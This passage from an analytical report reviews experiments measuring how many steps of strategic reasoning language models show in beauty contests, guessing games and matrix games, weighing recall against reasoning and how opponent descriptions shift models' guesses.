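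| Player | Beauty contest (*p* = 2/3, 11 players) | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 (2.23–2.46) | Failed the test | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 (2.87–2.87) | 0.69 (0.00–1.43) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 (0.79–0.91) | Failed the test | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| o1-preview | 4.42 (4.00–4.77) | 2.84 (1.78–4.08) | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) |
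| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 (0.00–4.23) | 1.94 (1.29–2.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.70) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 (2.39–2.72) | 1.51 (0.68–2.51) | 1.00 (1.00–1.22) |
| People | 0.00 (0.00–1.09) | 1.78 (0.81–3.00) | 3.14 (2.17–3.65) |

The human figure of zero in the beauty contest is doubtful. It comes from Nagel's students, but Camerer and colleagues estimated a τ of 1.1 for the same students. The likelihood method can treat guesses far from any predicted value as random, and human guesses are widely scattered. A model that answers the same question 100 times may hardly vary; for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval has no width. The method therefore probably underestimates how deeply people reasoned and exaggerates o1-preview's lead over them in the table.

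The intervals measure how much a model's answers to one prompt vary, not how much they would change if the prompt were reworded. Claude Sonnet 4's interval in the beauty contest runs from 0.00 to 4.23, so its estimate of 4.00 is weak evidence.

Kader and Lee also changed the beauty contest one feature at a time. The next table gives the estimates of τ.

| Player | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 4/3 | Two players | Number of players not stated | Median instead of average |
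|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| People | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

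GPT-4's estimated reasoning depth fell from 2.39 to 0.83 when the prompt omitted the number of players, a detail that should hardly matter to someone working through the game. The human estimates vary just as much, partly because they come from different experiments with different people. Whether a model reasons more deeply than humans therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. With the number of players unstated, people scored 3.01, above every model except o1-preview.

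The two-person guessing games are a harder test because more reasoning doesn't always mean a lower number. In one game, the player chooses from 100 to 900 and aims for half of the opponent's number, while the opponent chooses from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times the player's. The player's guess is 500 at level 0, then 150, 250, 112.5 and 187.5, before reaching the equilibrium of 100 at level 5. o1-preview did best, with a τ of 2.84 against 1.78 for the 88 people in the original experiment, although the two intervals overlap widely. It also gave the equilibrium answer more often than people did in 12 of the 16 games, compared with 10 games for Claude Sonnet 4, four for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

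In the 11–20 game, people did better than the models. Arad and Rubinstein's students mostly asked for 17 to 19, while o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 often asked for 20 or gave answers that looked random. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was an exception. It matched or exceeded people under the level-k model, but its τ of 1.00 in the cognitive hierarchy fit doesn't reflect this, because its requests formed separate clusters and a Poisson distribution has only one peak.

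A player may also request 20 out of caution, because it guarantees 20 points. Against Arad and Rubinstein's students, a request of 17 would have earned about 23 on average, but often only 17. In the costless variant, where going lower doesn't reduce the guaranteed points any further, τ rose to 1.60 for o1-preview, 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.89 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, compared with 2.45 for people. So the models' τ may have been lower than people's in the basic game partly because the models were reluctant to gamble, which a level-k analysis can't distinguish from shallow reasoning.

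Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models reason more deeply than standard models and, overall, more deeply than typical people. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Reasoning models showed deeper reasoning than people in the beauty contest, where the human benchmark is doubtful, but shallower reasoning in the 11–20 game, and the results of the guessing games were inconclusive.

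### Matrix games

Two other research teams used matrix games, which have a small payoff table, like those Stahl and Wilson gave to people. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested six standard language models on 15 such games, including four classics such as the prisoner's dilemma and 11 randomly generated games. The language models played one another for 30 rounds per game, and the researchers fitted both kinds of model to their choices, allowing levels 0 to 3.

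| Model | Average level (level-k) | Average level (cognitive hierarchy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All six models averaged roughly one step of reasoning or less. The prompt required them to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first on one measure and third on the other, although both measures were calculated from the same choices.

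Liu and colleagues then gave the models a record of all previous rounds, which raised every model's average. Letting each model consult an adviser, which was another copy of the same model, lowered the average for every model except DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect that the conversations made the models more cooperative. If so, the lower averages may not mean shallower reasoning. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so any player at level 1 or above defects, and the fitted model can only treat cooperation as level 0 or a mistake. But the prompt described a game of many rounds, in which cooperating can earn more overall. A player might also cooperate out of concern for the other player.

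Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 runs of each, and used a version of the cognitive hierarchy model that allows for inconsistent play. In it, a level-k player chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(γ × k × expected payoff of the action)

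so players at higher levels pick the best-paying action more reliably. The factor γ allows for the difficulty of the particular game. The table gives the estimated τ for five of the models in six of the games.

| Game | o1-preview | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Granite 3.1 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cooperation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
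| Mixed-motive | 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Sequential | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Uncertain opponent type | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Signalling | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The three reasoning models in the table, o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, led most of the 13 games. But o1-preview scored 4.7 in the competitive game and only 0.1 in the mixed-motive game, which is a type of prisoner's dilemma. Granite 3.1 (3B), a small model from IBM, outscored o1-preview in all six cooperation and mixed-motive games. o1-preview probably scored lower because it often cooperated where the theory expects a strategic player to defect, not because Granite reasons more deeply.

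High estimates of τ are also weak evidence of deep reasoning. The value 4.2 recurs across models and games, apparently because a model made the same choice in all 30 runs and the estimate reached its upper limit. In a game with only two or three choices, the best response soon stops changing from one level of reasoning to the next, so a τ of 4 mostly indicates that the model chose consistently.

Instructing models to think step by step had mixed effects. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.1 to 4.3 in the competitive game but fell from 3.4 to 0.3 in the cooperation game. Jia and colleagues suggest that the instruction helps models whose reasoning is weak and can distract stronger ones. But the estimates are so noisy that low scores would tend to rise and high scores to fall on a second measurement even if the instruction did nothing.

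Jia and colleagues compare models with people on a single game, SW10, taken from earlier research. Seventeen models scored higher than the human subjects, counting versions with the step-by-step instruction as separate models, and people ranked in the middle. They describe this as a snapshot.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of GPT-4's reasoning depth range from 0.25 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment to 2.39 in Kader and Lee's. Part of the gap comes from using different scales, since the first figure is based on the level-k formula and the second on a cognitive hierarchy model. Another part comes from the chance to reason before answering. Kader and Lee required only that the final answer be in square brackets, so GPT-4 could reason in writing first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to think step by step alone raised GPT-4's estimate from 0.25 to 1.25.

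The examples in the prompt may also have contributed. Kader and Lee's instructions for the main beauty contest include a worked example in which the reader wins by choosing 14, very close to the level-3 guess of 14.8. A model whose guesses move towards numbers it has just read would look like a deep reasoner. This can't be the whole explanation, because most models scored lower on the version that left the number of players open, which used the same example.

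The role a model is given can also affect how deeply it appears to reason. Kader and Lee told every model to act as a human decision maker, so a model that followed the instruction well might hold back and play as it thinks a person would. Jia and colleagues gave models personal profiles and found that GPT-4o's estimated depth rose with a woman's profile and fell with a man's, though a capacity for reasoning shouldn't depend on the profile's gender.

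The generation of model matters too, although these experiments overlap too little to show by how much. The clearest evidence comes from Kader and Lee's guessing games, where o1-preview took about two more steps than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two of the standard models couldn't calculate a best response. Kader and Lee also expect standard and reasoning models to become less distinct, since developers can train newer standard models on the output of reasoning models.

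All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Liu and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4o generation, from 2024, and the strongest models that Jia and colleagues tested were o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The newest model in Kader and Lee's experiments is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The studies' figures for own depth describe these older models, and current ones can probably carry out more steps.

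### Reasoning or recall

The beauty contest and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises this as an objection to the usual benchmarks. On these benchmarks, models reach equilibrium in named games whose solutions occur thousands of times in their training text, so a model could score well by recognising the game.

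Kader and Lee's version with *p* = 4/3 is a simple check. The target is higher than the average, so successive levels guess 50, 66.7, 88.9 and then the limit of 100, which is the equilibrium. The logic is the same as before and takes fewer steps, yet o1-preview, at 0.95, was the only model with a τ above zero. Kader and Lee think this is probably because the literature mostly discusses versions in which guesses fall. People also did badly (τ = 0.36), so the game itself may be part of the difficulty.

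When the models played this version for ten rounds and saw the average after each, the choices of all except Gemini 1.5 Flash rose to about 100. As with Nagel's students, the models could have reached that number by following the average as it moved, without reasoning any more deeply.

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered familiar games. They started with a 16-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 4 points a round and mutual defection pays 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets 1. The researchers then kept the labels but changed the payoffs to those of a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players. Mutual cooperation now pays 6 each, and a lone defector gets only 4.

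If the other player cooperates with probability q, the average payoff is 1 + 5q for cooperating and 2 + 2q for defecting, so cooperating is better in a single round whenever q is above one third. Against a partner who chooses either move with equal probability, the average payoffs are 3.5 and 3. A model that works from the payoffs should usually cooperate, while one that recalls "defect in the prisoner's dilemma" won't.

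The table gives average total points when each model played another copy of itself with a plain prompt.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 32.0 | 68.0 |

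*Cooperation in every round earns 64 points in the first game and 96 in the second. Defection in every round earns 32 in both.*

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that many models adapt to the new payoffs and that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often fail to exploit them fully. But the three models with perfect scores cooperated in every round of both games. Their totals rose because the payoffs did, so the comparison doesn't show that they recalculated anything. Their cooperation did depend on the opponent, since they earned about 30 of a possible 32 points against a program that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode changed its behaviour, from constant defection to cooperation in some matches. DeepSeek-R1 barely changed its behaviour, which is consistent with recalling the prisoner's dilemma but also with believing that the other player would defect.

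A second test kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and changed only the labels, to "stag" and "hare". According to Georgousis and colleagues, the stronger models stayed stable and Mistral Large became less consistent. But the published scores show several models averaging 96 points against copies of themselves. Under the stated payoffs, two players can't both earn more than 64, so it is safer to set this test aside.

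Georgousis and colleagues' clearest evidence of recall comes from rock–paper–scissors. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. They tripled the stakes when paper meets rock, which changes the equilibrium to 60% scissors and 20% each for rock and paper, because every player has to guard against paper. Many models still played each move close to a third of the time. An opponent can exploit this textbook answer by playing paper, which earns about two thirds of a point per round on average.

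Training can produce a more general skill, within limits. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* describes models trained specifically on matrix games. They were tested on games with three moves per player, hidden inside larger games with twelve moves per player. When the extra moves could be ruled out one after another as inferior, models trained on worked examples succeeded 95% of the time (plus or minus 8 points over three training runs), and a second training method reached 90% in one run. When the extra moves were chosen at random, the trained models failed. This suggests they had learned to eliminate bad options but not to solve larger games in general. The result reveals little about whether an ordinary chatbot recalls its answers.

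Recall explains the failures with *p* = 4/3 and the unchanged play in rock–paper–scissors much better than it explains o1-preview's success in the 16 guessing games, which few texts discuss and which have many different solutions. The randomly generated games in *CHBench* also have no famous solutions, but the models couldn't write out their reasoning there, so their low reasoning levels don't show what they could have done if allowed to.

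### What a fitted depth leaves open

Suppose o1-preview's τ of 4.42 in the main beauty contest reflects how deeply it can reason. In a cognitive hierarchy model with that τ, a player who takes four steps guesses about 16. With 11 players, a guess of 16 implies an expected average of about 25. Nagel's students averaged 37, and the best guess against them was about 25, so 16 would have been too low. Against the newspaper readers, who averaged 23, it would have been nearly perfect. Kader and Lee's prompt described the other players only as human decision makers, which fits both groups.

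In the two-player version, 0 never loses, so the best guess doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. o1-preview's τ was 7.09, and Kader and Lee describe its play as almost fully rational. If it could work out that it should guess 0 against one opponent, its higher guesses against ten may reflect a belief that people don't reason that far, which would be the opposite of full projection. This inference is shaky because the two-player game takes only one insight, that the lower number always wins, while the larger game takes a chain of steps. The two-player prompt also contained examples in which the lower number won. The other models guessed higher in the two-player version, with τ at 2.33 or less. They may not have noticed that the lower number always wins, or they may have been following the prompt's instruction to act as human decision makers, since most people don't notice it either.

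The matrix games are less useful here. Liu and colleagues found that a model's estimated level barely changed from one opponent to another and took this as a sign that their measure is robust. But their basic prompt mentioned only "your opponent" and gave no history, so a model had nothing to adjust to. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the other players had human first names, such as Bob and Cindy, but were copies of GPT-4.

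Kader and Lee's experiment would have revealed more if it had replaced the ten people in the prompt with random-number generators. The best guess would then have been about 32, and a change in a model's answer from 16 to about 32 would have shown that its first answer depended on a belief about people.

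## Experiments that change who the opponent is said to be

Kader and Lee kept the same opponents throughout their main comparison, but three other research teams have varied the opponents while keeping the rules of the beauty contest the same. A model that projects its own reasoning onto everyone should hardly change its guess when the opponents change, while a model with separate beliefs about students, professors and other AI systems should change it. All three teams found large changes in the models' guesses.

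### How far guesses move with the opponent

Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 versions of the game from five earlier experiments with people and gave them to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered each version 50 times, starting afresh each time, for a total of 4,000 answers. The prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a short description of the opponents, and asked for a whole number and an explanation.

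The sharpest contrast involved the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The model faced either 23 opponents who had all scored high on this test or 23 who had all scored low. The table gives the average guesses.

| Model | High scorers, *p* = 1/2 | Low scorers, *p* = 1/2 | High scorers, *p* = 2/3 | Low scorers, *p* = 2/3 |
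|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.36 | 21.00 | 8.48 | 27.88 |
| GPT-4o | 9.40 | 22.76 | 8.60 | 30.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.02 | 19.36 | 19.38 | 23.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 16.58 | 0.38 | 24.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 12.60 | 0.46 | 23.10 |

When *p* was two thirds, Llama guessed close to 0 against the high scorers and 23 against the low scorers. A model that recognised the game and gave the textbook answer would have guessed 0 both times, as would one that expected everybody to reason their way to equilibrium. Alekseenko and colleagues designed six comparisons in which a sensible player should guess lower in one version than in the other. These also included conference audiences against first-year students and calm opponents against angry ones. All five models' guesses differed in the expected direction in all six comparisons.

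In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested five descriptions of the opponent in one version of the game, with 11 players and *p* = 2/3. The table shows the level each model's answers matched most often. The figure in brackets is the average step of reasoning at which the model first reached its final answer, capped at 10.

| Model | Not specified | Human | LLM | Expert | "Yourself" |
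|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 (2.2) | 2 (2.3) | Equilibrium (9.6) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 (3.8) | 2 (2.5) | 4 (4.1) | Equilibrium (7.9) | Equilibrium (10) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 (2.5) | 2 (2.3) | 3 (3.9) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) |
| o3-mini | Equilibrium (10) | 2 (3.6) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 (3.2) | 3 (2.8) | 4 (3.8) | 4 (6.0) | Equilibrium (10) |
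| DeepSeek-V3 | Equilibrium (8.2) | 4 (5.3) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 3 (3.7) | 3 (2.9) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) | Equilibrium (10) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Equilibrium (7.6) | 2 (2.1) | Equilibrium (10) | 5 (5.8) | Equilibrium (10) |

OpenAI's o3 reasoned all the way to equilibrium against experts, other language models and itself, but stopped at level 2 against people, although it was evidently able to go further. In a separate test, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told each model how many levels its opponents reasoned and asked for the best response. Most models could follow the reasoning to fairly deep levels, and their mistakes in the beauty contest were mostly arithmetic errors.

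The models' written reasoning sometimes goes deeper than the reasoning they attribute to their opponents. One version of the game used numbers from 1,250 to 8,761 and set *p* at 0.9. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode reasoned down to 3,285, the level-4 answer, then decided that most people would stop sooner and submitted 3,650, the level-3 answer. It reasoned past its eventual answer in 37% of 100 runs, and o3 did so in 21%. The submitted numbers are consistent with the written reasoning, although such reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

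Three models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small 3.2) assumed equilibrium play when the prompt did not specify the opponent, and dropped to level 4 or level 2 when it described the opponent as "human". But o3 treated an unspecified opponent just as it treated a human. Its result counts against mirror-imaging as the explanation, although the other three models' behavior resembles that of an analyst who projects their own reasoning when they have nothing else to go on. If models filled the gap with their own reasoning depth, o3 should have gone at least as far as o3-mini, which is weaker on standard reasoning tests. My best guess is that the three models recalled the textbook answer, which is the obvious thing to write when nothing in the prompt suggests a particular kind of player.

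Two of the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, behaved similarly. Both guessed below 0.1 on average against two "individuals experiencing neither anger nor sadness", a description that fits almost anyone.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kyung-Hoon Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against opponents described as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, giving 4,200 answers. Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as consistently distinguishing between the opponents. Across those 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. The table gives the medians for a selection of models.

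| Model | Humans | Other AI models | "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows come from the seven models that Kim set apart, most of which are older or smaller. Of the 28 models, only GPT-4.1 nano behaved as full projection predicts, with a median of 0 against every opponent. However, a model that had only memorised the answer would do the same.

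### Do models overestimate people?

*AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, an HSE University press release about the experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, reports that models overestimate the rationality of human opponents, "whether first-year undergraduate students or experienced scientists". The models therefore often play "too smart" and lose.

The evidence is that the models guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues give the average human guess for four versions with 18 players, and the five models' averages were lower in 18 of the 20 comparisons. But a good player should guess lower than the others, because the target is only a fraction of the average. In Nagel's two-thirds game, a player who guessed the human average of 36.73 would have been about 12 points too high.

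A fairer test compares each model's guess with the best guess against the people who actually played. The best guesses in the next table are this report's own calculations. With 18 players, the best guess is 0.486 times the others' average when *p* is one half, and 0.654 times that average when *p* is two thirds.

| Opponents | People's average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
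|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects, *p* = 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.1 | 12.72 | 20.42 | 19.58 | 9.17 | 2.00 |
| Students of various subjects, *p* = 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.0 | 16.22 | 22.01 | 22.24 | 14.86 | 2.80 |
| First-year economics students, *p* = 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.2 | 20.56 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
| Conference audiences, *p* = 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.4 | 15.34 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 7.38 | 0.72 |

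In the first row, Claude Sonnet 4 came within half a point of the best guess. GPT-4o underestimated the students' reasoning, since its guess of 20.42 would have been right if they had averaged 42. Llama greatly overestimated it, with a guess of 2.00 that would have been right if they had averaged 4.

Across the whole table, the models guessed too low 11 times and too high nine times. Three of the 11 low guesses missed by about two points or less, and Llama made four of the other eight. The headline is least accurate for the two groups that the press release mentions. Four of the five models guessed too high against first-year economics students, and three of the five did so against conference audiences, so most of them underestimated these opponents.

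The paper claims only that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players see theirs. That could be true without the models being wrong, since people may underrate one another. The claim also assumes that people who guess high have a low opinion of the other players, but many guess high because they haven't thought the game through.

Some of the accurate guesses in the table may be luck. GPT-4o mini guessed between 19 and 24 in every row, so it was bound to be close to the best guess in some row. GPT-4o raised its guess by less than two points when *p* went from one half to two thirds, although the best guess rose by 11. Both models may be recalling 22, the level-2 answer to the two-thirds game, which appears in many accounts of how people play. Six of Kim's 21 models had a median of exactly 22 against humans. A model can recall a sensible number as easily as it can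 recall 0. Kim's experiment used only *p* = 2/3, so it can't distinguish a remembered number from a prediction about people.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Alekseenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a paraphrased prompt, and again with a story about contestants on a television show who put stones into a pot. In the version from the table's second row, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed between 16 and 17 with all three wordings. GPT-4o mini went from 22, which was slightly too low, to 34 with the paraphrase and 29 with the television show, which were both clearly too high. Llama guessed 6.60 with the paraphrase and 0.00 with the television show, so it still overestimated its opponents. But in a similar game against 15 undergraduates, the paraphrase alone raised Llama's average guess from 2.76 to 17.78.

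The other two experiments give little support to the headline claim. In a large group, Kim's median of 20 against humans implies an expected average of 30, about the middle of the range for real groups. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that five of their eight models gave the level-2 answer most often against humans, which implies an expected average of about 34 with 11 players. DeepSeek-V3 is the exception, because its level-4 answer implies an average of about 15, lower than even the game theorists' average in the data that Camerer and colleagues collected.

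None of these experiments had models compete with people, so none measured winning or losing. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer by entering 20 models in two-thirds games that people had already played on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments, and counting how often each model would have won.

| Model | Sessions won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
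| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |

The win rate expected by chance depends on group size, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. The non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 won about twice as often as the reasoning model GPT-5.4. This would fit with OpenAI's reasoning models overestimating how well people reason, but win rates don't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high, and Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in the comparison, did nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

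### What the prompts said about the model itself

Alekseenko and colleagues wanted each model to stand in for one of the original participants, so their prompt told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc."

These results are hard to use as a test of projection because the model is told that its opponents are exactly as clever as it is, which makes projection the correct inference. If the model can reason all the way to 0, it has good grounds for expecting them to do the same. Llama's guess of 2.80 against undergraduates might be a reasonable conclusion from a false premise in the instruction.

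The instruction could also push guesses up. A model playing a person with a low score on the reflection test might reason less deeply to fit the role. Its guess of 23 would then come from this pretended limit, not from any particular view of the other players.

One of the researchers' checks suggests that this happened to some extent. They added a sentence saying outright that the model itself had a low score, like its opponents. The opponents were the same as before, but guesses rose in all ten cases (five models and two values of *p*), by about five points on average. Llama's rose by 10 and 12 points. Giving the model a high score made little difference, presumably because the models were already playing that way. The extra sentence may also have drawn more attention to the opponents' weakness, so the role may not explain all of the rise.

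The results from the two-player versions don't fit well with the idea that models were carefully predicting their opponents. With two players, a guess of 0 never loses, so there is no reason to treat a professor differently from a first-year student. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 21.70 against first-year students and 13.88 against conference audiences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 22.58 to 5.54. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 500 explanations from these versions, and it found none that identified 0 as the safe choice whatever the other player does. The models seem to have associated sophisticated opponents with low numbers, whether or not the opponent's sophistication affected the best guess.

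Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's prompt has different problems. They called the model "a very smart decision-maker", explained what level-0, level-1 and level-2 players do, and told it to use that chain of reasoning. They also included an example in which a guess of 14 wins. A model that answers at level 2 after reading this did not come up with the idea unaided. However, they used the same text for all five opponents, so it can't explain why o3 stopped at level 2 against humans but played the equilibrium against experts.

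Of the three prompts, Kim's is the clearest test of whether the gap between humans and AI depends on role-playing. It included the name of the game, the type of opponent and an instruction to think step by step, but no traits for the model to adopt. The gap was as large with this prompt as anywhere else, so role-playing is not needed to produce it.

### Larger models, same opponents

A direct test of projection is to make the model more capable and keep the opponent the same. Alekseenko and colleagues ran all 16 versions on Llama models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives average guesses for six versions. The first five use *p* = 2/3, and the last has three players and *p* = 0.7.

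| Opponents | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 53.00 | 38.72 | 42.50 | 34.08 | 17.66 |
| First-year economics students | 49.78 | 43.26 | 43.37 | 35.52 | 29.36 |
| Conference audiences | 63.64 | 44.50 | 55.86 | 33.10 | 11.59 |
| High scorers on the reflection test | 49.50 | 39.40 | 44.03 | 30.30 | 9.66 |
| Low scorers on the reflection test | 47.41 | 35.79 | 43.28 | 34.96 | 32.10 |
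| Angry people | 25.92 | 32.62 | 35.37 | 40.60 | 39.62 |

The first row looks like projection, because the guess falls from 53.00 to 17.66 as the model grows, even though the students stay the same. The largest model's guess is about six points below the best guess of 24.0. Alekseenko and colleagues take the trend as a sign that larger models reason more deeply.

The same trend could have other causes. The smallest model was probably not responding to any belief about the students, since 53.00 is a best guess only if they average 81. The larger models may have been better at working out a response. They have also learned more game theory, including what researchers have found about human players. A more accurate belief about the students would have lowered the guess from 53 to 24 without any projection, leaving only the last six points of the decline to explain.

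The other rows count against simple projection. Between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the guess fell by 21 points against high scorers but by only 3 against low scorers, and it hardly changed against angry people. If larger models simply projected their own deeper reasoning onto every opponent, the guess would have fallen against all of them. The largest model also guessed 10 points too high against first-year economics students and came within a point of the best guess against conference audiences. The difference in guesses between opponents grew most with size, although a larger model may also be better at playing the role assigned by the prompt.

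Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar series on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in an 18-player game with no description of the opponents. Larger models guessed lower at most temperature settings, but only when two of the six models were excluded. Four models would line up in perfect order by chance one time in 24.

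The two exceptions show how much besides belief can affect a guess. The 32-billion model answered 44.44 at every temperature. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, which suggests that the model ruled out impossible targets twice and stopped, without estimating what a typical player would do. The 3-billion model averaged about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters at 4-bit precision, and about 44.5 at 8-bit precision. An observer who saw only the guesses would have concluded that one copy faced near-perfect reasoners and the other faced people who hardly reason. Teo argues that size sets the level a model plays at. Because the prompt didn't describe the other players, the experiment can't show whether that level reflects the model's own depth of reasoning or the depth it attributes to others.

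Kim's data allow a comparison that avoids some of these difficulties. Twelve of the 21 models had a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI. The other nine, except GPT-4, had medians between 2 and 11 against models like themselves. If models projected their own reasoning onto people, the first group should also have guessed lower against humans. Instead, the two groups guessed about the same against humans, with averages of 20.1 for the first and 19.1 for the second, by this report's calculation from the published medians.

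### AI opponents and the question of self-awareness

Kim calls the ability to tell these opponents apart "self-awareness" and concludes that it emerges as models advance. Kim says explicitly that the word refers to behaviour and not to consciousness, but the term still implies more than the experiment measured.

To count as self-aware, a model had to guess lower against AI than against humans, and no higher against "AI models like you" than against other AI models, so it could qualify without treating models like itself any differently from other AI. Twelve of the 21 had medians of 0 in both AI conditions, and the median gap between those conditions was 0 across the group. Kim counts eight models with a gap in their medians (the published table shows nine), and the average gap was 1.15 points, compared with 15.64 points between guesses against humans and guesses against other AI. The test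 mostly detects a belief that AI plays closer to equilibrium than people do.

People hold that belief too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player, two-thirds game for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models, and the share of students who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. By the logic of Kim's main comparison, this shift would suggest some self-awareness, but it reflects the students' opinion of AI and isn't evidence of how they see themselves.

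Practice may explain part of the drop in the average, because every student played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with the three-player human game, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The students' explanations are clearer evidence. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, a belief that has little to do with how deeply the models reason.

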